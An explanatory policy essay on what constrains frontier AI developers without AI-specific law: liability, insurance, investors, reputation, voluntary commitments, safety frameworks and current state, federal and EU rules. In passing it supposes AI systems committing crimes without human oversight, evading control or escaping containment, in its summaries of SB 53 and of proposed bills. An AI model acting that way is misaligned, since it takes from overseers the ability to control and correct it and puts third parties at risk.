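# What governs frontier AI when there is no AI regulation: voluntary commitments, safety frameworks, liability, insurance, investors and reputation

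## What "no regulation" means, and how assurance is judged

Frontier AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and pressures that shape how companies build and release the most capable AI systems. It includes laws written for AI, as well as older or less formal influences such as lawsuits, insurance terms, shareholder demands, promises to governments and concern for reputation. People debating a proposed AI law often compare it with "no regulation", and the result depends on how many of these other influences they count. A weak rule may be a large improvement over having no constraints at all, but add little where the threat of a lawsuit already makes companies careful.

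### Frontier developers and measurable proxies

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. It also counts companies as frontier developers if they substantially extend an existing frontier model, for instance by training it further. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot and puts it on its website is only a customer of a frontier developer.

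Nobody can measure the danger of a model directly, so lawmakers often attach duties to a measurable proxy. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, so developers have to count the operations they use. Above the threshold, they must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains.

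Lawmakers like compute thresholds for practical reasons. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, developers can estimate it before building a model, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to confirm the figure. But compute is a looser measure of danger. Better algorithms can quickly make a threshold out of date, and a compute figure leaves out how widely people use the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways a developer can reach frontier capability while staying under the threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model and spending more computation when the model answers a question instead of when it trains. Figures on use after release would track risk better but may be hard to collect, a trade-off that *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) treats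 as central to the choice of threshold. Whether a compute threshold with these faults is better than none depends on what a developer would face without it.

### The no-regulation baseline

The no-regulation baseline is everything that would still constrain a frontier developer if no law targeted frontier AI specifically. The word "baseline" comes from regulatory analysis. Guidance from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes it as what would likely have happened without the rule being analysed.

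The no-regulation baseline excludes the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Because such laws already exist, the baseline is partly a thought experiment. It keeps the general law. Tort law lets injured people sue whoever injured them, contract law holds a developer to its agreements with customers and suppliers, consumer protection law forbids deceiving buyers, and securities law forbids misleading investors. The baseline also keeps private pressure from insurers, who can refuse cover, investors, who can sell, and engineers, who can resign.

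That general law can apply to AI without mentioning it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that tort law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company owes that duty to anyone it foreseeably puts at risk. In one of the paper's examples, researchers at a developer ask a new model to write a sophisticated computer worm, to see whether it can. The worm escapes through a weakness in the test environment and damages machines around the world. The developer may well have to pay for the damage, even without an AI statute.

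How far this reaches is uncertain. US states have disagreed about whether gun makers should answer for mass shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect that they could disagree similarly about AI developers when criminals misuse their models. The Mercatus Center advises agencies to consider several baselines when the facts are unclear. That seems right for frontier AI, because "no regulation" could be noticeably stricter in a state whose courts are receptive to such claims than in a neighbouring state.

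General law still applies in the baseline. The owners of the damaged machines can go to court, and a developer cannot legally lie to its shareholders about the accident. Hardly anyone proposes removing those laws, but "AI is unregulated" can sound as if they didn't exist. US federal practice is more careful. The White House's *Circular A-4 Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for agencies, lists "the option of not regulating" among the approaches an agency should weigh, and its alternatives to federal regulation include voluntary action by companies, product liability suits by consumers, and state regulation. The baseline, however, excludes laws that target frontier AI whichever government passes them, so it leaves out state regulation of that kind.

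The baseline can also be confused with an industry regulating itself under government supervision, because both are called "self-regulation". Ogus (1997) notes in *Self-Regulation* that the word covers everything from private arrangements that make no use of legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces. Only the private arrangements belong to the baseline. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, described a supervised kind and found partial versions of it in aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals. Businesses do much of the work in that model, but the state keeps a central role in setting norms, monitoring and enforcement, as a chapter of *Regulatory Theory* stresses. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a similar system for AI, in which competing private bodies would write the standards and run the audits,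 and a government body would license them and review the licences periodically. This might feel private to a developer, but it falls outside the baseline because it rests on public authority directed at frontier AI. The baseline does include a safety policy that a company writes for itself and can rewrite without asking anyone.

### Assurance, safety, deterrence and compensation

Assurance is justified confidence, held by people outside the company, that a system's risk is acceptably low. The term comes from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance*, and technical standards now use it widely. One definition from NIST, the US standards agency, is "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Confidence based only on advertising or a long run of luck is not justified, so it does not count as assurance.

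NIST's wording doesn't specify who should have confidence. For frontier AI, the confidence of outsiders such as users, insurers, investors and policymakers matters most, because the results affect them and they have little ability to check them. Brundage and colleagues aim for confidence that even people strongly sceptical of the companies could share.

Safety is a property of the system, while assurance depends on the evidence outsiders have about it. If one developer tests its model for months and another skips testing but happens to build something harmless, both models are safe. An outsider who sees only that neither model hurt anyone cannot tell which developer to trust with the next one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes the same distinction within formal safety arguments. Such an argument typically ends in a yes-or-no claim, such as that releasing a system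 poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and whoever decides on the release still has to ask how likely the claim is to be true.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense, ties assurance to a system operating within a defined scope and asks that the assurance hold throughout the system's life. If a developer gives its model a new tool, earlier test results may become worthless. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which provide increasing confidence. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on what the company supplies, so it can catch mistakes but is less likely to catch fraud. The highest would detect a company that was actively trying to deceive its auditors. They say nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

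Deterrence is different from assurance. A mechanism deters when the threat of a loss makes a company take more care, which can happen without outsiders learning anything. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that under strict liability, where an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, a court needs to observe only the harm, not the precautions the injurer took. The threat of liability may therefore work very well while giving the public a reason to expect precautions but no evidence about them.

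Compensation is money for the victims. It can also occur without deterrence, as when a victim's own accident insurance pays for the loss but does nothing to discourage the person who caused it. A fine that goes to the state deters people without compensating anyone.

### Before harm and after harm

Economists distinguish between controls on a dangerous activity that apply before harm occurs (*ex ante*) and those that apply afterward (*ex post*). *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) uses the example of medicines, which are subject to both. A manufacturer must run specific tests before the US Food and Drug Administration will license a drug for sale, and patients can sue if the drug injures them anyway.

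The two differ in what triggers them. The agency can refuse a licence because test results are missing, even if the drug is harmless, whereas a damages claim needs an injured patient. The prospect of a claim may make the manufacturer careful years earlier, but the manufacturer alone decides how careful to be, and if it decides badly, no one steps in until a patient is hurt.

Neither kind is always better. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen contrast a homeowner cutting down a tree, where the threat of a lawsuit is far cheaper than a permit system, with air pollution, where general rules are cheaper than a lawsuit for each person affected. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) reduces the choice to four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. His analysis favours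 direct regulation for activities with significant hazards to health or the environment.

Liability and safety regulation can also work together. A company that cannot predict what standard a court will apply may take too little care, or too much, and a safety standard set in advance can correct the error. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example where this uncertainty is large. They also find that when liability is in force, the efficient standard is lower than the one a regulator should choose if the standard stood alone. How strict a new rule for frontier AI needs to be therefore depends partly on how much care the baseline already induces.

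Brundage and colleagues observe that independent scrutiny of cars, aircraft and food often began only after major disasters. Waiting for a disaster before introducing scrutiny is tolerable only if people can recover from the first one.

### Third-party harm

Third-party harm is harm to people who are neither the developer nor its customers and so have no contract with it. If a thief uses an AI model to empty the bank account of someone who isn't a customer of the developer, the victim is a third party and may never find out that a model was involved.

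Customers have ways to protect themselves that third parties lack. They can ask for test results, negotiate a guarantee or buy from a competitor. In principle, potential victims could also bargain with whoever endangers them, but Shavell explains that this fails for most accidents between strangers because the victims do not know in advance who will injure them. Pressure from customers therefore helps third parties only where both want the same thing. A business that buys an AI system will insist that it does not leak the business's data, but the business has much less reason to pay extra to stop strangers from using the same system to write a worm.

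### The four tests

Four questions show how much assurance a mechanism can give:

- **Information.** Does it bring out facts about the risk that outsiders did not already have?
- **Timing.** Can it step in before anyone is hurt?
- **Change of course.** Can it make the company do something costly that it would rather not do, such as delaying a release?
- **Severe harm to outsiders.** Does it still work when the victims are third parties and the losses are very large?

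Suppose, for example, that a carmaker sells a new brake that weakens on long descents, and its engineers suspect it. Three mechanisms might apply: a warranty that gives buyers free repairs, a lawsuit after a crash, and a compulsory test by an independent laboratory that can block the sale.

| Mechanism | Information | Timing | Change of course | Severe harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Little: only the carmaker sees the pattern of repairs | Sometimes, if the driver notices in time | Some, since repairs cost money | No: a pedestrian has no warranty |
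| Lawsuit | Yes, but late: a court can order the carmaker to hand over its engineers' memos | No | Yes, if damages cost more than a redesign | Yes, while the carmaker can pay |
| Laboratory test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the faults that the test covers |

The laboratory does best, but only if its tests can expose the fault. If its engineers test brakes only on flat roads, the faulty brake passes and the certificate gives people false confidence. The flat-road test is a measurable proxy that fails in the same way a compute threshold can. The lawsuit does better than its place in the table suggests, because it doesn't require anyone to have anticipated the fault. Brakes are also an easy case, because engineers have long experience of how they fail, and one failure injures only a handful of people, whom a large carmaker can afford to compensate.

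### The six mechanisms

In the baseline, six mechanisms act on a frontier developer.

- **Voluntary commitments** are public promises, usually to a government, and they come with no penalty for breaking them and often no monitoring, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*
- **Safety frameworks** are documents in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
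- **Liability** lets people whom a system has injured sue the developer, which gives the developer a financial reason to take care beforehand.
- **Insurance** puts a price on carelessness, because an insurer that may have to pay a developer's damages can charge more, demand precautions or refuse cover.
- **Investors** can press managers to avoid risks that threaten the value of the company, or take their money elsewhere.
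- **Reputation** makes careless conduct expensive when customers leave, staff resign or the public turns hostile.

Several of these mechanisms depend on one another. Liability insurers have no risk to price unless courts award damages, and investors have little financial reason to ask about safety unless a bad safety record would cost the company money through lawsuits or lost customers.

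## The laws that already apply, and why today's behaviour is a biased sample

The largest frontier developers already have legal duties in California and the European Union, so their behaviour in 2026 is a biased sample of what they would do without AI regulation. The size and direction of the bias depend on what each law requires and when it began to apply.

### What is in force in December 2026

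| Law | Applies from | Once-voluntary practice it makes compulsory | Who must comply | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publishing a safety framework and following it; publishing risk assessments with each new model | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million a year | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
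| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Assessing and reducing large-scale risks | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

In SB 53 (AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025), the legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily" made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The law makes the practice mandatory. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, through a weapon of mass destruction,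 a crime the model commits without human oversight, or a model that evades control.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which also applies when a company breaks its own framework. Because these duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue.

The governor signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them. Illinois enacted a third such law in July 2026. It goes further than the other two by requiring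 an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

The European rules have the largest penalties. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports a ceiling of 3% of turnover, which is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can also demand access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, or ask it to withdraw the model from the market. But the office describes talks with companies as its first tool, so fines may be rare.

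Most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out a way to meet these duties. ITPro reported that Google and OpenAI had agreed to the code but Meta had refused because, according to its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, the code went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act even though it did not sign the code.

### The dispute in Washington

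The state laws may not last. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The Attorney General issued a memo on a litigation task force in January (Department of Justice, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). In April the department joined the developer xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, the only state law the order had singled out (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The Colorado law is about discrimination by AI systems, so the case does not directly test SB 53. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 will stand unless a court or Congress removes it.

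Congress could do so through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws on model development for three years, as the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) suggests. They narrowed the override and introduced part of the draft in July as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the act's targets.

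The FRONTIER Act would replace those laws with stricter federal duties. Large developers would need an annual audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also have to give a licensed independent body continuing access to their records and risk assessments. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use, at first for up to 45 days. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January.

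Senate negotiators have been discussing a bill of their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care for developers, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

In June, Anthropic asked Congress to leave state AI laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). The company also wrote a bill, and on 16 October Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would require the Commerce Department to get a federal court order before blocking a model and to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety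 bill after a safety backlash*). Independent evaluators would register with the department but need no licence.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He says it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, because it would also prevent state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. But he credits the draft with better provisions on company security and on models escaping containment. Anthropic replied that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

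Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Developers deciding today how openly to report their tests have good reason to expect more AI laws.

### Three sources of bias

The simplest problem is that a practice can stay the same while the reason for it changes. Publishing a safety framework was voluntary before 2026, but California's SB 53 now requires it of large developers. These developers may also be complying with the law when they publish system cards, the reports that companies release alongside new models, because SB 53 lets them meet their reporting duty by including the required information in one. Counting frameworks and system cards in late 2026 to judge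 how well the industry regulates itself would therefore partly measure legal compliance.

The second problem is the shadow of regulation, meaning the influence of a possible or partial law on conduct that looks voluntary. A company may publish its tests to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary, or to encourage them to copy its methods if they pass one. Copying would give the company an advantage, because it would already comply when the law took effect and its rivals might not.

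The first strategy failed in California, where the legislature noted the voluntary frameworks and made them compulsory anyway. The second had more scope. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that amendments recast the bill's "safety and security protocols" as frontier AI frameworks, limited the framework requirement to large developers and cut the $10 million maximum penalty. In New York, the final amendment reduced penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

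None of this proves that any company adopted a safety practice for political reasons. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Anthropic supported SB 53 while several trade groups opposed it or sought amendments, and a company that sincerely believes in safety frameworks would want its competitors to have them too. Sincere and strategic companies behave alike while a law is likely, but only the strategic ones would cut back if that threat faded. The executive order of December 2025 might have tested this, but New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later and Illinois followed within seven months.

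Developers also faced the prospect of regulation before these laws took effect. A California senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, almost a year before it took effect, and developers were publishing frameworks during that time.

The third problem is that one state's law can change how companies behave in other states. A developer trains a model once and sells it in many places, so it is often cheaper to run one set of tests that satisfies the strictest law than a different set for each market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws have created a "de facto national compliance standard". If so, a user in Texas benefits from California's law, and careful conduct in a state without a frontier law is poor evidence of what companies do when no law applies.

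This is a law firm's expectation, and the firm did not measure what companies do in each state. It is most plausible for tests and documents, which cost about the same however many markets they serve. It is less plausible for restrictions on sale, because a developer can withdraw a model from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere.

### A framework published after SB 53

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue publishes a safety framework in March 2026 that covers all ten topics on SB 53's list. The framework also includes a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. The company promises that if a model crosses this threshold, it will postpone the release until outside experts have approved the safeguards.

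The law requires both the document and its coverage of the ten topics, so neither is evidence of what the company would do without the law. The promise to postpone is better evidence because it goes beyond what SB 53 requires. A developer must describe its thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside evaluators, but SB 53 sets no threshold of its own and never requires a delay or an outsider's approval. If the company's 2025 framework already contained the same promise, a duty under SB 53 cannot explain it, although the pending bill may have encouraged it.

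Now suppose a new model crosses the threshold in June and the company delays it by a month. Breaking the promise would have violated the law, but the fine alone probably does not explain the delay. If the model would have earned $2 million a day, the delay cost about $60 million, while the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. The gap would probably remain large even if the Attorney General counted several violations. The company may have feared lawsuits, a scandal or the loss of its staff, all of which would also exist in the baseline. The law may still have contributed by making a scandal worse, because breaking a safety law would damage the company's reputation more than changing its mind.

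The lesson would be clearer if the company had released the model at once, because a company that breaks a promise despite a legal penalty would probably have broken it without one.

Gaps in the document are harder to interpret, because SB 53 allows a developer to redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. A missing test result could mean that the company ran no test, or that it ran one and lawfully redacted the result.

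### When law makes companies promise less

So far the bias makes companies look better than they would be without the law, but the law can also weaken their commitments. Once a broken promise carries a fine, a cautious lawyer will advise making fewer promises. "We will postpone the release" becomes "we will consider appropriate measures", which is almost impossible to break. SB 53 allows this because it specifies which topics a framework must cover but not how demanding the commitments must be. The federal FRONTIER Act would reduce the problem by having officials set minimum requirements.

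Public disclosure could also shrink. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the public will see only an anonymized annual summary. A developer that might once have described an accident on its blog may now decide that filing a confidential report is enough.

Meta's refusal to sign the European code fits this pattern, since the company cited "legal uncertainties" when it turned down a promise with legal consequences. This is weak evidence, though, because Meta also objected to the code's contents. The effect may not be large in California, where the fines are small, the ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, and a company that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company could still write a vague framework from the start. Without these laws, companies might publish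 fewer safety documents, but some of those documents might contain bolder promises.

### Reading the evidence on each mechanism

These biases suggest some rules for weighing what companies do:

- **Check the date and the place.** Conduct before August 2025 predates the European duties, and conduct before January 2026 predates California's. It is better evidence about the baseline, but it still happened while legislators were considering laws.
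- **Look for what the law did not require.** A delayed release or a stricter threshold shows more than a document that every large developer must publish.
- **Compare the cost with the penalty.** When a company gives up far more than it could have been fined, something besides the fine probably moved it.
- **Take broken promises seriously.** Good conduct under a law may disappear without it, while a company that breaks a promise despite a penalty is unlikely to keep it once the penalty is gone.
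- **Treat vague promises with care.** They may reflect indifference to safety or only a lawyer's advice, and an earlier version of the same document can help to tell which.
- **Use companies outside the law's reach, cautiously.** Developers with revenue below $500 million need not publish a framework in California, so their choices are closer to the baseline. They also have less money and attract less public attention than the largest companies, which may explain some of the difference.

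## Promises made to governments

Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no penalty of its own, but it can have other consequences for a company. Journalists and campaigners can compare the promise with what the company later does. The company will also want things from the same government, such as contracts or lenient legislation, and officials who feel misled have less reason to help. If promises fail altogether, legislators may replace them with a law.

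The threat of legislation was public from the start. When the first AI companies made their promises at the White House in July 2023, President Biden called them a promising step but also said that managing the risk would require new laws (*Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, among them Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) lists eight promises:

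- have people inside and outside the company attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone who steals them can use to run the model
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model
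- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

Promises that mention particular models cover only new ones at the frontier. In July 2023 that meant models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version changed the threshold to the signing company's own best model, which extended the promises to firms well behind the leaders. A cheaper model weaker than the company's best falls outside the September version, even if millions of people use it.

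The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. The officials who obtained the promises have since left, and the Trump administration, which revoked Biden's executive order on AI, never asked for them. But nobody has withdrawn them, so they still stand.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to a second, more demanding set of promises, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more joined later. The signatories promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain what they will do if a model reaches one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) highlights the strongest clause, in which companies promise "not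 to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The companies also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

As written, the Seoul promises do well on all four tests. They concern severe harm, and they would bring out information, apply before anyone is hurt and force a company to give up a release. But the company chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a line, so a company that sets its thresholds high enough never has to withhold a model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the voluntary commitments of frontier labs as failing on four of its six dimensions and strained on the other two. One reason is that the only form of accountability is the labs' own reports, which no outsider verifies.

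### How well companies kept the White House promises

Wang and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive check. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, giving 480 scores. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

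Wang and colleagues divided the promise on model weights into three indicators: secure storage of the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. In the score tables in the full version of their paper, Anthropic earned the first point for describing its security controls and the second because its safety framework mentions an insider risk programme. It missed the third because the framework discusses managing access in general, but not access to the weights specifically. Adobe scored zero on all three, each with the note "No relevant evidence found."

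OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53% in the results of the published paper, though the abstract on the journal page for Wang and colleagues gives 52%. Averages for the separate promises varied much more:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
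| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The average score for weight security comes from the paper's abstract and is based on 11 companies scoring zero. The results section gives 23% instead. The two figures differ because the text lists Palantir among the zeros, while the score tables show it with full marks. Weight security has the lowest average under either figure.

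Companies did best on promises that were easy to keep. All 16 published what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

### What the scores can and cannot show

Under this method, a company that discloses nothing about a promise gets the same score as one that broke it. Only the promise on public reporting committed companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its model weights very well, say nothing about it and score zero. Withholding details can even be sensible, since a detailed account of security measures may help a thief.

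Other features of the study push scores up. Companies that make no audio or image models received full points for marking such content. Anthropic got four points this way, and its score would fall from 80% to 77% without those indicators. A point is also weak evidence of quality. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, reported that the reward programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the promise but excluded jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Wang and colleagues gave all three companies a point for including AI in those programmes.

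The average also includes firms that barely build models. Wang and colleagues concede that a promise to protect weights makes little sense for a company that mostly uses other people's models. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, are a better sample of frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon averaged 74% overall and 44% on weight security. Both scores are well above the averages for the full group, but Meta scored zero on weight security.

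The study also cannot show what companies would have done without the promises. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, the scores partly measure which companies were willing to sign early, and signing may have changed very little.

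Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept a promise without publishing the evidence, but they reply that the companies made high-profile promises partly to earn public trust, and outsiders still could not tell what most of them had done. For every indicator on weight security, at least one company had published something, so the others could probably have published more without risking their security. The reply is persuasive about assurance, because outsiders have no justified confidence in a promise they cannot verify, even if the company keeps it. But the 53% figure measures how much companies disclosed, not the share of promises they kept.

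### The record on the Seoul promises

Publishing a framework is the easiest Seoul promise to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. The other eight signatories had not kept the promise. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes no framework from 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

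The largest American developers published safety frameworks, though some were late. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported just after the February deadline that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least part of what they promised. xAI had produced only a draft. It then missed its own deadline for the final version (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*), but METR's list later included a framework from the company.

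It is much harder to tell whether companies follow these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. It found much of the wording too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The Seoul text lets a company revise its approach if it publicly explains why, but some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification.

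The promise to hold back a dangerous model would cost companies the most to keep, and it has fared worst. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if a model approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes several advocates. The panel's safety grades are therefore open to dispute, but it is easier to establish whether a pledge was weakened, because anyone can compare the old text with the new one.

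### Late and missing safety reports

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is a short report on how a developer built and tested a model. Google's head of product for Gemini explained on 3 April that the company considered the model an "experimental" release, according to a timeline from the campaign group PauseAI. A six-page card followed on 16 April. It first mentioned outside testers in an update on 28 April, which did not name them, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. A longer report appeared in late June.

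In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* reports that Google told TIME magazine the institute received this model only after its release.

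Whether Google broke its promises depends on details they leave open. The White House text requires a report on each significant new model but sets no deadline, so a report three weeks late may still comply. The Seoul text calls for a risk assessment before deployment but does not define deployment. The lawmakers asked Google to define it as the moment the public can use a model. That seems the natural reading, because a model that anyone can use for free carries the same risks whatever the company calls the release.

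OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1. The company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. This is a reasonable defence under the September 2023 wording, which covers only models more powerful than the company's best, but it also shows how much a company can release without having to publish a report. Meta published a card for Llama 4, but Nolan describes it as about as brief as Google's.

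All three releases came before the European and Californian duties took effect, so they are fairly good evidence of how companies behave without regulation. Google's case suggests that a company under criticism will eventually publish something, but Google did so only after people had been using the model for weeks.

### When a broken promise is illegal

A company that breaks a promise to a government may also have deceived the public, which consumer protection law forbids. The main enforcer in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means, roughly, that it would affect the consumer's decision.

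*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary from the week of the first White House signing, argues that this test covers the commitments. Company leaders affirmed them in public, and several companies repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. State authorities have almost the same powers as the FTC.

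Suppose a developer tells customers that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one that no outsider has seen. The FTC would have a plausible case, because the statement is specific and false, and a bank choosing a supplier might well rely on it. The FTC would have almost no case against a developer that promised to "prioritize" research on risks to society and did very little, because nobody can prove that the promise was false. Many of the White House promises are also too vague to prove false.

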